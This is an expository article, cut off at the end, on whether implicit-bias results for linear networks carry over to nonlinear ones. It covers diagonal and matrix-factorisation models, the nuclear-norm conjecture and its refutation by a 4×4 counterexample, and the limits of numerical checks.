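# Do implicit-bias results for linear networks hold with nonlinear activations and cross-entropy loss? What numerical checks can and cannot show

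## Implicit bias, linear networks and what a theorem about them assumes

Implicit bias, or implicit regularisation, is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some zero-error solutions and not others, even though the training objective has no penalty that favours them. Researchers study it mostly in neural networks, where it may help explain why very large models predict well on new data.

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from some setting of the weights and changes them to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the targets in the training data. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction where the loss falls fastest. Modern networks often have many more weights than training examples. Each example puts about one condition on the weights, so the weights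 can still move in some directions without changing any training output. A network that can fit its data perfectly can therefore usually do so in infinitely many ways, and these fits may differ on other inputs. They all have zero loss, so the loss alone doesn't determine which one training finds. That also depends on the initial weights and on how the weights enter the function.

Researchers dispute how much of the success of neural networks implicit bias explains. Vardi's survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) gives the common view that networks generalise well even without an explicit penalty on complexity, so gradient methods must favour fits that generalise. The rival "volume hypothesis" is that good fits take up most of the space of perfect fits, so almost any search would find one. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko tested this in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*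 (2026) on small image classifiers whose weights take only two values. They estimated how many weight settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy, with 30, 300 and 600 training examples. The advantage of gradient training over a randomly drawn perfect fit generally shrank as the training set grew. For matrix factorisation, where the network is a product of trained matrices, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that the need for gradient descent depends on the network's shape, and that gradient descent is needed when the network is wide relative to its depth.

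### One equation, two answers

Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and one training example, the input (1, 2) with target 5. The model fits the example perfectly whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, for example with weights (5, 0), (1, 2), (0, 2.5) or (−1, 3).

When gradient descent minimizes the squared error (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)² from (0, 0), the gradient is always 2(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) times the input (1, 2), so the weights stay on the line through the origin in the direction (1, 2). With a step size of 0.05, they move to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75), and the residual w₁ + 2w₂ − 5 halves at each step. They converge to (1, 2), the only perfect fit on that line. This is also the perfect fit with the smallest Euclidean norm (the l2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares), which is √5, or about 2.24.

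Now write each weight as a difference of squares, w₁ = u₁² − v₁² and w₂ = u₂² − v₂², and train the u's and v's instead. Every pair (w₁, w₂) is still available, so the model can express exactly what it could before. Start all four numbers at the same small value α, which puts w₁ and w₂ at zero again. Let r be the current error w₁ + 2w₂ − 5 and x = (1, 2) the input. For very small steps the chain rule gives

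du_i/dt = −4 r x_i u_i and dv_i/dt = 4 r x_i v_i.

Each number changes at a rate proportional to its own size, so it grows or decays exponentially, and the second pair does so twice as fast as the first because x₂ is twice x₁. Writing s for the accumulated error, −4 times the integral of r over time, the solution is

w₁ = α²(exp(2s) − exp(−2s)) and w₂ = α²(exp(4s) − exp(−4s)).

If α is small, s has to become large before the model fits, and then w₂ is close to w₁²/α². Since w₂ must end near 2.5, w₁ must end near 1.58α. For α = 0.01 the end point is (0.016, 2.492), and as α goes to zero it tends to (0, 2.5). The fit (0, 2.5) has a larger Euclidean norm than (1, 2), but it has the smallest l1 norm (the sum of absolute values) of any perfect fit, 2.5 compared with 3 for (1, 2).

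In *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020) ran this experiment with target 1 instead of 5, which divides every answer by five. They trained three two-layer architectures, all of which can represent any linear function of the input. For small starting weights, their theory predicts that the fully connected network ends at (0.2, 0.4), the diagonal one at (0, 0.5) and the convolutional one at (0.33, 0.33). The end points of the runs matched its predictions.

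In the plain model the final weights are a multiple of the input, while in the difference-of-squares model the values arcsinh(w_i/2α²) are, as the formulas for w₁ and w₂ show. This second relation is the first-order condition for minimising a function Q_α(w) among all perfect fits. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for any number of weights and examples, if training reaches zero error, it reaches the perfect fit with the smallest Q_α. When α is large, Q_α behaves like the squared l2 norm. This is the kernel regime, in which a network behaves like its linear approximation at the start of training. When α is small, Q_α behaves like the l1 norm. This is the rich regime, in which the network's internal features change.

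### Networks, losses and margins

A linear network has several weight matrices and no activation functions, so its output is W_L⋯W₂W₁x for an input x. The output is linear in the input but not in the weights, and many weight settings give the same function. For example, multiplying a layer by any invertible matrix and the next layer by its inverse leaves the product unchanged (Wendin and Altafini, 2025, *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*). In a diagonal linear network, the matrices are diagonal, and each input coordinate is multiplied by its own product of scalar weights. The difference-of-squares model is a two-layer variant. Practical networks put a nonlinear activation function between the layers, most commonly the ReLU, which replaces a number z with max(0, z).

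Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. The weights θ then follow the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), where L is the loss. The equations for u and v above are an example of this.

The loss determines what kind of limit training can have. The square loss, the squared difference between output and target, can reach zero at finite weights, where training can stop. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, whose two-class form is the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−q)), where q is the output multiplied by the label, +1 or −1. The exponential loss exp(−q) decays the same way as q grows and is easier to analyse. The logistic and exponential losses are positive for every finite q, so they cannot reach zero at finite weights.

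Two examples from Yun and colleagues are the input (1, 2) with label +1 and the input (0, −3) with label −1. The linear classifier with weights (1, 2) gets both right, with q equal to 5 and 6, and its total logistic loss is about 0.0092. Doubling the weights changes no classification and lowers the loss to about 0.00005, and doubling them again lowers it further. No finite weights make the loss zero, so a run that drives the loss toward zero must send the weights to infinity. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, therefore study the direction of the weights, θ divided by its norm. The direction can converge, and it alone determines the predicted class.

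The margin of a classifier is its smallest q over the training set. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c to the power L. A ReLU network of L layers without bias terms has this property, but adding skip connections, which carry a value past a layer, generally removes it. In a homogeneous network, dividing the margin by the weight norm to the power L gives the normalised margin, which depends only on the direction of the weights and so can be used to compare directions. For the two examples above, the normalised margin is 5/√5, about 2.24, in the direction (1, 2) and 2 in the direction (0, 2.5). Gradient training of a linear classifier converges to the direction with the largest normalised margin.

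For deeper networks, the results often concern a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point of the problem of minimising the squared norm of the weights while keeping q at least 1 for every example. A KKT point satisfies these constraints, and its weight vector is a combination, with non-negative coefficients, of the gradients of the q's that equal exactly 1. For a homogeneous network, every optimum is a KKT point, but a KKT point may not be an optimum. Take the diagonal network a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂ and the single input (1, 2) with label +1. Setting a₁ = b₁ = 1 and the other weights to zero gives a KKT point with squared norm 2. Setting a₂ = b₂ = √½ and the other weights to zero also gives q = 1, but with squared norm 1. A continuous path from the first setting to the second keeps q at 1 while the norm steadily decreases, so the first setting is not even a local optimum.

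Some predictions concern whole matrices. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along its principal directions, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, and researchers often minimise it as a convex stand-in for rank. The stable rank is the squared ratio of the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) to the largest singular value. A matrix with singular values 3 and 1 has rank 2, nuclear norm 4 and stable rank 10/9. If the 1 shrinks to 0.01, the rank is still 2, but the stable rank falls almost to 1. The stable rank is therefore more informative than the rank for trained weights, whose singular values are rarely exactly zero.

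### The usual assumptions

A typical theorem about implicit bias makes some, but rarely all, of five assumptions: the network has no activation functions, training follows gradient flow, the starting weights shrink to zero, training lasts for infinite time, and the data satisfy some condition. An ordinary experiment with a ReLU classifier on images violates the first four, and the fifth can be hard to check.

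Without activation functions, the trained network reduces to a single vector or matrix, and the theorem only has to identify it. With ReLU, each unit is active on some examples and inactive on others, and this pattern can change during training. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) calls this data-dependent selection of examples a fundamental difference from linear models. Its exact results cover networks of one or two neurons and require sufficiently high-dimensional data.

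Every run on a computer takes finite steps and so departs from gradient flow. In the plain two-weight model this is harmless for step sizes below 0.2, which all lead to the same (1, 2). But in general, gradient descent with step size η cannot settle stably at a minimum where the curvature of the loss exceeds 2/η, as Vardi explains, so finite steps can rule out fits that gradient flow would reach. Some theorems cover finite steps only under extra conditions. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) treats ordinary gradient descent for smooth networks, which excludes ReLU, and treats ReLU networks only under gradient flow. For diagonal linear networks of more than two layers, *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) extends the gradient-flow analysis to gradient descent and to stochastic gradient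 descent, which estimates each gradient from part of the data.

No experiment can reach the limit of vanishing initialisation, because if the u's and v's above start at exactly zero, their rates of change are zero and they never move. A run has to use some positive α, so it ends some distance from the limit. Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, worked out how this distance depends on α for difference-of-powers models like the one above. With two layers, the distance to the least-l1 fit shrinks like α² to the power 1 − ϱ, where ϱ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that depends on the data. In the two-weight example ϱ is ½, so a start ten times smaller brings the answer ten times closer. When ϱ is near 1, as in their experiments with noisy data, the distance shrinks far more slowly. With three or more layers the power is 1 whatever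 the data. Woodworth and colleagues had already warned that two-layer models may need exponentially small starting weights, which can make the limit computationally infeasible to approximate.

Assuming infinite training time is mild for the square loss in the plain two-weight model, where the error halves at every step, but severe for cross-entropy. With cross-entropy, the direction of a linear classifier generally approaches its limit at a rate of 1/log T after T steps. If the distance were exactly 1/log T, coming within 0.1 would take about 22,000 steps, and coming within 0.01 more than 10⁴³. When Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits at a constant step size, the normalised margin was still rising slowly after 10,000 passes through the data. It rose much faster when they increased the step size as the loss fell. That schedule took the loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, which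 ordinary double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero.

The theorems differ most in their assumptions about the data. Classification results assume data that the network can separate, meaning that some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly. Regression results assume more unknowns than equations. Wendin and Altafini study the opposite case, in which the data determine the linear function and only its factorisation into layers can vary. Matt and Stöger assume for their main results that the least-l1 fit is unique. The equation w₁ + w₂ = 5 violates this, because its solutions (5, 0), (2, 3) and (0, 5) all have the minimum l1 norm of 5.

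Many theorems also assume that training converges in certain ways. Gunasekar and colleagues assume that the loss goes to zero, that the direction of the weights converges to one that separates the data, and that the direction of the gradient converges too. Nobody can verify these conditions before training, and a finite run can only provide evidence that they hold.

### Theorems, conjectures and numerical checks

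A theorem's conclusion is proved for every case that meets its conditions, and only for those cases. For example, Woodworth and colleagues proved which perfect fit gradient flow reaches if it reaches one, but did not address whether it reaches one. Published proofs can also contain errors. Yun and colleagues later reported that the conference version of their paper had wrongly claimed not to need one of the convergence assumptions, and they restored it.

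A conjecture is a general statement proposed on partial evidence, often experiments and a proof of a special case. A single counterexample refutes it, however many experiments are consistent with it.

A numerical check compares the outcome of a finite set of training runs with a prediction. If the two disagree, either the prediction is false or the runs did not meet its conditions. Yun and colleagues trained linear networks on the two classification examples above. After two million steps the loss was around 10⁻⁵ or below, but the learned coefficients still depended strongly on the starting point, which their theorem rules out in the limit. They attributed the disagreement to stopping before the loss reached zero.

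Agreement with a rule can also be ambiguous. The run that ends at (0.016, 2.492) fits "least l1 norm" and "least l½ quasi-norm" equally well, because both rules select (0, 2.5) on the equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The l½ quasi-norm is the square of the sum of the square roots of the absolute values. The second rule is a serious alternative because an explicit penalty on the squared weights of a four-layer diagonal network amounts to exactly that quasi-norm.

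Distinguishing the rules requires different data. With three weights and the equations w₂ = w₃ and 2w₁ + 5w₂ = 5, the least-l1 fit is (0, 1, 1) and the least-l½ fit is (2.5, 0, 0). The difference-of-squares model started at α = 0.01 ends near (0.15, 0.94, 0.94), which clearly favours the l1 rule. But ϱ is now 0.8 instead of ½, and the model ends more than ten times as far from the limit as it did from the same start with two weights.

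## The nuclear-norm conjecture: experiments agreed with it and a counterexample refuted it

When started from small values, the difference-of-squares model finds the vector with the smallest l1 norm among those that fit the data perfectly. A similar construction works for matrices. In matrix sensing, the task is to recover an unknown symmetric n × n matrix X from m measurements. Each measurement gives a weighted sum of the entries of X, ⟨A_i, X⟩ = y_i, where the symmetric matrix A_i holds the weights. If every measurement reveals a single entry, the task is called matrix completion. The model represents X as UUᵀ, where U is also n × n, and the entries of U are trained on the square loss. This is a two-layer linear network whose layers share their weights.

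A matrix X = UUᵀ is positive semidefinite, which means it is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Every positive semidefinite matrix can be written this way, so the factorisation does not limit the rank. The singular values of X equal its eigenvalues, so its nuclear norm is its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. If all the matrices are diagonal, the diagonal entries of X are the squares u_i², and the nuclear norm of X is the l1 norm of its diagonal. The result for vectors therefore suggests the conjecture that, for matrices, training from a small initialisation finds the perfect fit with the smallest nuclear norm.

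### Experiments and a proof for commuting measurements

Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, tested this guess on n × n matrices with n = 50. They computed m random measurements of a chosen matrix, then trained U by gradient descent until the loss reached zero. In one setting the matrix had rank r = 2 and they used m = 3nr = 300 measurements. Another setting also used 300 measurements, but the matrix had many nonzero eigenvalues, which decayed like 1/k^1.5. The hardest setting used a rank-2 matrix and only m = nr/4 = 25 measurements. A symmetric 50 × 50 matrix has 1,275 free entries, so even 300 measurements leave most of them undetermined. A symmetric rank-2 matrix of this size has 99 degrees of freedom, so 25 measurements can't determine it even if its rank is known.

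They ran each configuration from three random starts, with nearly identical results. When U started with norm 10⁻⁴ and the step size was 10⁻³, the nuclear norm of the trained matrix was almost equal to the smallest possible value. With 300 measurements, training also recovered the chosen matrix well. With 25 measurements it could not, but it still found a fit with low nuclear norm. For comparison, they trained X directly while projecting it back onto the positive semidefinite matrices. This also reached zero loss, but at fits with a much larger nuclear norm. Both methods had the same data and the same set of available matrices, so the low norm came from training the factor U.

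They then proved the guess for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that A_iA_j = A_jA_i for every pair. Under gradient flow, X follows

dX/dt = −(GX + XG), where G = r₁A₁ + … + r_mA_m

and r_i is the current error on measurement i. Commuting symmetric matrices share their eigenvectors. If training starts at X = αI, where I is the identity matrix, X keeps these eigenvectors throughout, and its k-th eigenvalue is α exp(2a_k). Here a_k is the k-th eigenvalue of s₁A₁ + … + s_mA_m, and s_i is minus the accumulated error on measurement i. These are the matrix versions of the formulas for w₁ and w₂ in the difference-of-squares model.

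As α shrinks, an eigenvalue of X can stay away from zero only if its a_k grows like ½ log(1/α). Divide every s_i by ½ log(1/α), call the results ν_i, and let N = ν₁A₁ + … + ν_mA_m. In the limit, N has eigenvalue 1 in every direction where X is nonzero, and eigenvalue at most 1 in all others. Any other positive semidefinite fit Z then satisfies

trace(Z) ≥ ⟨N, Z⟩ = ν₁y₁ + … + ν_my_m = ⟨N, X⟩ = trace(X),

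so no fit has a smaller nuclear norm than X.

The argument fails when the matrices do not commute. The solution is then a product of very many exponentials whose order matters, so it depends on more than the accumulated errors. A sufficiently erratic sequence of errors, alternating between measurements in the right pattern, could move X to almost any positive semidefinite matrix. Gunasekar and colleagues expected the errors in real training to vary smoothly, so that the effect of the ordering would vanish as the initialization shrank, and their numerical tests supported this. They conjectured that the matrices need not commute. Their formal statement covers training that starts from α times any full-rank positive semidefinite matrix. If the end point converges as α goes to zero, and the limit fits the data, then the limit has the smallest nuclear norm of all positive semidefinite matrices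 that fit the data.

They also solved the gradient-flow equation with a numerical solver as well as by gradient descent, and tried matrix completion with entries sampled uniformly and very unevenly. Finally, they searched 3 × 3 completion problems. A symmetric 3 × 3 matrix has six distinct entries, so there are 15 ways to observe four of them. For each way, they filled the four observed entries with every combination of ten values between −1 and 1, which gave 150,000 problems, and discarded those with no positive semidefinite completion. With initializations of norm 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵, most of the remaining runs ended near the minimum nuclear norm, and numerical error could account for even the largest deviation.

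Some of the larger experiments fit the conjecture less well. On a set of film ratings by 943 users, gradient descent reached a nuclear norm of 8,876, about 6% above the minimum of 8,391, but its error on held-out ratings was lower, at 0.263 compared with 0.288 for the minimum-norm matrix. Several simulated problems also showed a visible gap between the trained matrix and the minimum. Gunasekar and colleagues suggested that the initialization may not have been small enough, the solver may have been inaccurate, or the conjecture may have needed weakening. They considered the evidence strong for at least an approximate version.

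### What happens with fewer observations

Given enough suitable measurements of a low-rank matrix, the fit with the least nuclear norm is the original matrix, which is also the fit of lowest rank. A training method that favours low rank for some other reason also reaches that matrix. The two fits can differ only when there are too few measurements for nuclear-norm minimisation to recover the original.

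Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) ran the comparison in this range in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*. They had a theoretical reason to doubt the conjecture, having shown that its main support, the proof for commuting measurements, extends to products of any number of matrices. If the commuting case were a reliable guide, depth would make no difference. But in their experiments, products of three or four matrices recovered low-rank matrices from few observations much better than products of two.

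The experiments used random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10, with the number of revealed entries varied in steps of 250. For each problem, they compared the result of gradient descent at several depths with the least-nuclear-norm fit, computed with a convex solver. The initial weights had standard deviation 10⁻³, and further runs used half and a quarter of that. Training stopped when the loss fell below 10⁻⁶ or after a million steps. Each result summarised three random starts.

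Besides the nuclear norm, they recorded the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after normalizing them to sum to 1. A matrix with k equal nonzero singular values has effective rank k, and one with singular values 3 and 1 has effective rank about 1.75. Like the stable rank, the effective rank changes continuously as a small singular value shrinks.

With many observed entries, gradient descent converged at every depth to the original matrix, which was also the fit with the lowest nuclear norm. With few observed entries, it reached matrices that had a higher nuclear norm than the minimum-nuclear-norm fit, but had a lower effective rank and were closer to the original. The effect was stronger at depth 3 than at depth 2.

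The gap did not close as the initialization shrank, as it should have if least nuclear norm were the correct limit. This is evidence against the gap being only a result of too large an initialization. At depth 3 and above, a smaller initialization made no visible difference. At depth 2, the case covered by the conjecture, it moved the result further toward low rank. But a trend over a fourfold range of initialization sizes cannot establish a limit, so the experiment did not refute the conjecture.

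Arora and colleagues also noted that the visible gaps in the earlier plots occurred where measurements were scarce. They suspected that plotting effective rank would have shown an advantage for gradient descent in the same places. A theorem by Yuanzhi Li, Tengyu Ma and Hongyang Zhang, which had also seemed to support the conjecture, does not favour either rule. It assumes the restricted isometry property (RIP), which requires the measurements to approximately preserve the size of every low-rank matrix, and under that assumption there are enough measurements for the two rules to coincide.

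### Norms that grow without bound

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) contains a proof for a problem where low norm and low rank conflict. A 2 × 2 matrix W has three known entries, W₁₂ = W₂₁ = 1 and W₂₂ = 0, and only W₁₁ is free. Setting W₁₁ = 0 makes both singular values 1 and gives the smallest possible nuclear norm, 2. As W₁₁ grows, the larger singular value goes to infinity and the smaller one to zero, so a W that fits the known entries exactly can come arbitrarily close to rank 1 but never reach it.

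In the counterexample, W is a product of two or more unrestricted matrices, trained by gradient flow from a balanced start, in which neighbouring factors have matching sizes in a precise sense. The determinant of W then cannot change sign during training. If it starts positive, W₁₁W₂₂ stays greater than W₁₂W₂₁. As the loss goes to zero, W₁₂W₂₁ approaches 1 and W₂₂ approaches 0, so W₁₁ must go to infinity. By the time W₂₂ has fallen to 0.01, W₁₁ must be around 100 or more. Every norm and quasi-norm of W therefore grows without bound, while its effective rank falls to 1.

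With the usual random initialization, the determinant is positive with probability one half, however small the initial weights are. The argument assumes that the loss goes to zero. Razin and Cohen proved this for two factors starting from a multiple of the identity. In their experiments with ordinary gradient descent, the free entry grew as the loss fell, and it grew furthest with three or more factors.

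This does not strictly contradict the conjecture, which applies only if training has a finite limit that fits the data. The exact problem also has no positive semidefinite solution, since W₂₂ = 0 would force W₁₂ to be zero. Changing W₂₂ from zero to a small number ε removes the divergence. If the determinant starts with the appropriate sign, the free entry then ends at a size of at least roughly 1/|ε|, although fits with far smaller norms exist. So no single norm describes in general what unrestricted matrix products do. Refuting the formal conjecture, which is about UUᵀ, required a separate counterexample.

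### A 4 × 4 counterexample

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, found one later that year. Their 4 × 4 matrix has three known entries above the diagonal, with values 1, R and R, and the same values mirrored below it. For R = 100, the problem and two of its solutions are:

```
Known entries            Least nuclear norm       Rank 1

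  ?    ?    1  100       100    1    1  100         1    100    1    100
  ?    ?  100    ?         1  100  100    1       100  10000  100  10000
  1  100    ?    ?         1  100  100    1         1    100    1    100
100    ?    ?    ?       100    1    1  100       100  10000  100  10000
```

The minimum nuclear norm is 400. The nuclear norm of a positive semidefinite matrix is its trace, and here X₁₁ + X₄₄ is at least 2X₁₄ = 200 and X₂₂ + X₃₃ is at least 2X₂₃ = 200. The middle matrix attains this minimum. The matrix on the right has trace 1 + 10,000 + 1 + 10,000 = 20,002. For general R, the two norms are 4R and 2R² + 2.

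Gradient flow approaches the matrix on the right as its starting point shrinks to zero. While U is tiny, the errors hardly change, so dU/dt is approximately QU, where Q = y₁A₁ + … + y_mA_m. In this example, Q is the matrix of known entries with zeros in place of the question marks. The component of U along each eigenvector of Q grows exponentially at a rate equal to the corresponding eigenvalue. If the largest eigenvalue is positive and strictly greater than the next, its component eventually exceeds all the others by any chosen factor. If U starts small enough, this happens while the approximation still holds, and X is then almost exactly rank 1.

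Li and colleagues proved that the flow afterwards stays close to the path it would take from a start of exactly rank 1. If this path remains bounded and ends at a perfect fit, then gradient flow from a vanishing start ends at the same fit. In the example, the top eigenvector of Q has the form (x, y, x, y), and the rank-1 path keeps that form. The loss along it is

½(x² − 1)² + (xy − R)²,

whose only stationary points are (0, 0), (1, R) and (−1, −R). The path is bounded, and the loss along it falls below its value at zero, so it cannot end at (0, 0). The other two points both give the rank-1 matrix with nuclear norm 20,002. The problem meets every condition of the conjecture, and the limit has 50 times the minimum nuclear norm. The conjecture is therefore false.

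The systematic search could not have found this example, because it was limited to 3 × 3 matrices. Running the 4 × 4 problem on a computer would not have exposed it either, at least for R = 100. The two largest eigenvalues of Q, μ₁ and μ₂, are then about 100.5 and 99.5, so the leading direction grows only slightly faster than the second. Li and colleagues estimate that the part of the solution outside rank 1 is at least of the order of α to the power 1 − μ₂/μ₁, where α is the scale of the initialization. This power is about 0.01, so making that part ten times smaller requires an initialization about 10¹⁰⁰ times smaller.

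At an ordinary starting size, the two directions are almost equally strong when the model begins to fit the data. Their eigenvectors are close to (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), and equal amounts of the two add up to a matrix with 100 wherever the least-norm solution has 100 and 0 wherever it has 1, so training only has to make a small correction. Gradient flow from X = 10⁻⁴ I ends at a nuclear norm below 401, and even from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ I the norm stays below 500. A researcher who had tried this problem numerically would have counted the result as support for the conjecture, even though the problem is a counterexample to it.

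A smaller R makes the effect visible. With R = 2, the eigenvalues are about 2.56 and 1.56, and the nuclear norms of the two solutions are 8 and 10. Gradient flow from 10⁻¹⁰ I ends at a nuclear norm close to 10. But the difference between the norms is 2(R − 1)², which is too small to distinguish from numerical error if R is very close to 1. A numerical search for a counterexample would have needed a moderate R, a very small start and a pattern of known entries for which low rank and low nuclear norm conflict.

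### Data that only one matrix fits

Before the conjecture was refuted, Geyer, Kyrillidis and Kalev (2018) questioned whether the original recoveries were evidence of implicit bias. Their paper, *Implicit regularization and solution uniqueness in over-parameterized matrix sensing*, showed that the data and the positive semidefinite constraint can sometimes determine the matrix completely. Any algorithm that fits the data under that constraint must then return this matrix, whatever its implicit bias.

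Requiring a matrix to be positive semidefinite can determine it uniquely even when there are fewer measurements than unknowns. For example, a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix has three unknown entries. Suppose we measure its trace as 2 and its off-diagonal entry as 1. Infinitely many symmetric matrices fit these two measurements, but only one is positive semidefinite. Its determinant cannot be negative, so the product of its diagonal entries is at least 1. Since those entries are non-negative and sum to 2, both must equal 1.

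The general result requires noiseless measurements and a positive semidefinite true matrix of low rank r. The measurement matrices must be random Wishart matrices, which are sums of more than n + 1 products zzᵀ of Gaussian vectors z and therefore have only positive eigenvalues. The number of measurements must be at least a constant times nr, and the measurements must satisfy a version of the RIP after a change of variables.

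The main step of the proof is a change of variables. Some weighted sum of the measurement matrices has only positive eigenvalues, so one can choose coordinates in which that sum becomes the identity. In these coordinates, the data fix the trace of every positive semidefinite fit. The trace of such a matrix equals its nuclear norm, so all these fits have the same nuclear norm. A known theorem shows that under the RIP condition the true matrix is the only fit with the least nuclear norm, so it must be the only positive semidefinite fit.

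Geyer and colleagues tested the idea on measurements from quantum physics, which are not Wishart matrices, with matrices from 16 × 16 to 128 × 128. They minimised the nuclear norm, minimised the Frobenius norm, and fitted the data with only the positive semidefinite constraint. All three came within 0.005 of the true matrix, and gradient descent on a full-size U came within about 0.03. Such different objectives should agree if only one positive semidefinite matrix fits the measurements. In problems of this kind, recovering the true matrix does not show whether gradient descent is biased towards low norm or low rank.

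The explanation does not extend to the 2017 experiments. With n = 50 and r = 2, the 25 measurements are only a quarter of nr, too few to determine even a rank-2 matrix. The theorem does not cover the 300-measurement runs either, because their measurement matrices were also Gaussian, with eigenvalues of both signs. The comparison runs show more directly that more than one fit existed, since training X itself produced a positive semidefinite matrix that fitted the same data but had a much larger nuclear norm. The film ratings also had very different fits, with nuclear norms of 8,876 and 20,912. Gradient descent on the factors therefore did select among different fits in these problems, although the nuclear norm did not correctly describe that selection in general.

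The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a unique fit, and Geyer and colleagues left open which other measurements guarantee one. An experimenter can test whether a fit is unique by fitting the same data with a different objective or algorithm. If two perfect fits differ, the fit is not unique. Repeated agreement makes uniqueness more likely but does not prove it.

### What replaces the nuclear norm

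Li and colleagues replaced the norm with a procedure they call greedy low-rank learning. The first phase starts from the zero matrix, takes a tiny step along the top eigenvector of Q, and trains a rank-1 matrix from there. If no positive semidefinite matrix fits the data better than the result, the procedure stops. Otherwise it computes the same kind of eigenvector from the remaining errors, adds a tiny new column to U in that direction, and trains all the columns together at rank 2. It keeps adding one column at a time until it meets the stopping condition.

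Li and colleagues claim that gradient flow from a vanishing start follows the same path as the procedure. Near each stationary point where the procedure pauses, the argument about exponential growth applies again, and the fastest-growing direction determines how the flow leaves. The proof is complete for problems that a rank-1 path solves, which covers the counterexample. For later phases, it assumes that the flow comes close to each stationary point with a suitable alignment and that the largest eigenvalue there is unique. Li and colleagues expected these conditions to hold in typical problems but left their justification to later work.

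They checked the full claim on 20 × 20 matrices of rank 3, with about 30% of the entries known. They ran gradient descent from 20 random starts at each starting size, and its path moved closer to the greedy path as the starting size shrank. In a similar problem with about 25% of the entries known, the greedy procedure fully recovered the original matrix, but the least-nuclear-norm fit did not.

Greedy learning does not always minimise rank. The three-weight equations from the previous section give an example when written as conditions on a 3 × 3 matrix: X₂₂ = X₃₃ and 2X₁₁ + 5X₂₂ = 5. Here Q is diagonal with entries 10, 25 and 0, so the greedy procedure first learns X₂₂, which settles at 25/26. This does not satisfy the conditions, because X₃₃ is still zero. The remaining errors make X₃₃ grow next, and the second phase ends at the diagonal matrix with entries 0, 1 and 1, which has rank 2 and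 nuclear norm 2. Setting X₂₂, X₃₃, X₂₃ and X₃₂ to 1 and everything else to zero gives a rank-1 fit with the same nuclear norm. Gradient flow started at αI does not find this fit, because the measurement matrices are diagonal and the off-diagonal entries therefore stay at zero.

Arora and colleagues had already used examples of this type against another natural replacement for the nuclear norm, the Schatten quasi-norms, which sum the singular values raised to a power below 1 and so approximate rank more closely. In these examples, the flow reaches a fit with the smallest possible nuclear norm, but that fit is not even a local minimum of any such quasi-norm. Arora and colleagues argued that a description of the implicit bias would have to follow the training path, and derived how the growth rate of each singular value depends on its current size and the depth of the product.

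Depth also affects how small the initialization must be. Li and colleagues proved that, for products of three or more matrices initialized at a multiple of the identity, the flow comes within a distance of order α of the rank-1 solution, provided the greedy procedure finds one and further regularity conditions hold. The power of α doesn't depend on the gap between the eigenvalues, as it does for two matrices. In their experiments, products of three or four matrices reached low-rank solutions from initializations around 10⁻³, while products of two needed much smaller ones. This fits the earlier observation that only the two-matrix results changed when the initialization shrank.

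The survey *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the general conjecture as false, but notes that recovery of low-rank matrices does hold under RIP assumptions. Another survey, *Compressive Sensing* (2026), describes a geometric candidate to replace the conjecture. The factorisation gives the space of matrices a curved geometry, in which gradient flow on the factors becomes ordinary gradient flow on their product. The equations suggest that this flow favours fits where a volume defined by the geometry is largest. The survey also reports how often gradient flow on products of two, three and four matrices recovers 20 × 20 matrices of rank 2 from Gaussian measurements. These runs measure how well the method works, but a successful recovery cannot distinguish the volume rule from greedy learning if both select the original matrix.

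## Minimum-norm fits in regression: what one ReLU neuron changes

The norm rule that failed for matrix products provably holds for a model with a single weight vector w and output w·x. If gradient descent on the square loss starts from zero and converges to a perfect fit, that fit has the smallest Euclidean norm of all perfect fits. The run in the first section that ended at (1, 2) is an example.

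The proof is short. The gradient of ½ Σ (w·x_i − y_i)² is Σ r_i x_i, where r_i is the current error on example i. Each step therefore adds a combination of the inputs to w, and w stays in their span. Let w be the perfect fit that training reaches and z any other perfect fit. Both give the same output on every training input, so z − w is perpendicular to every input and hence to w. By Pythagoras,

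‖z‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖z − w‖²,

so z has the larger norm. From a nonzero start, the same argument gives the perfect fit closest to the start. Vardi notes that the result also extends to stochastic gradient descent.

The argument relies on the facts that the steps are combinations of the inputs and that the perfect fits are the solutions of a set of linear equations. With a ReLU, the first fact still holds, but the second does not.

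### An example that only has to stay inactive

Suppose there are two training examples, x₁ = (1, 0) with target 1 and x₂ = (−1, 1) with target 0. To fit both exactly, a linear model must have w₁ = 1 and −w₁ + w₂ = 0. The only solution is (1, 1), so it is also the least-norm fit.

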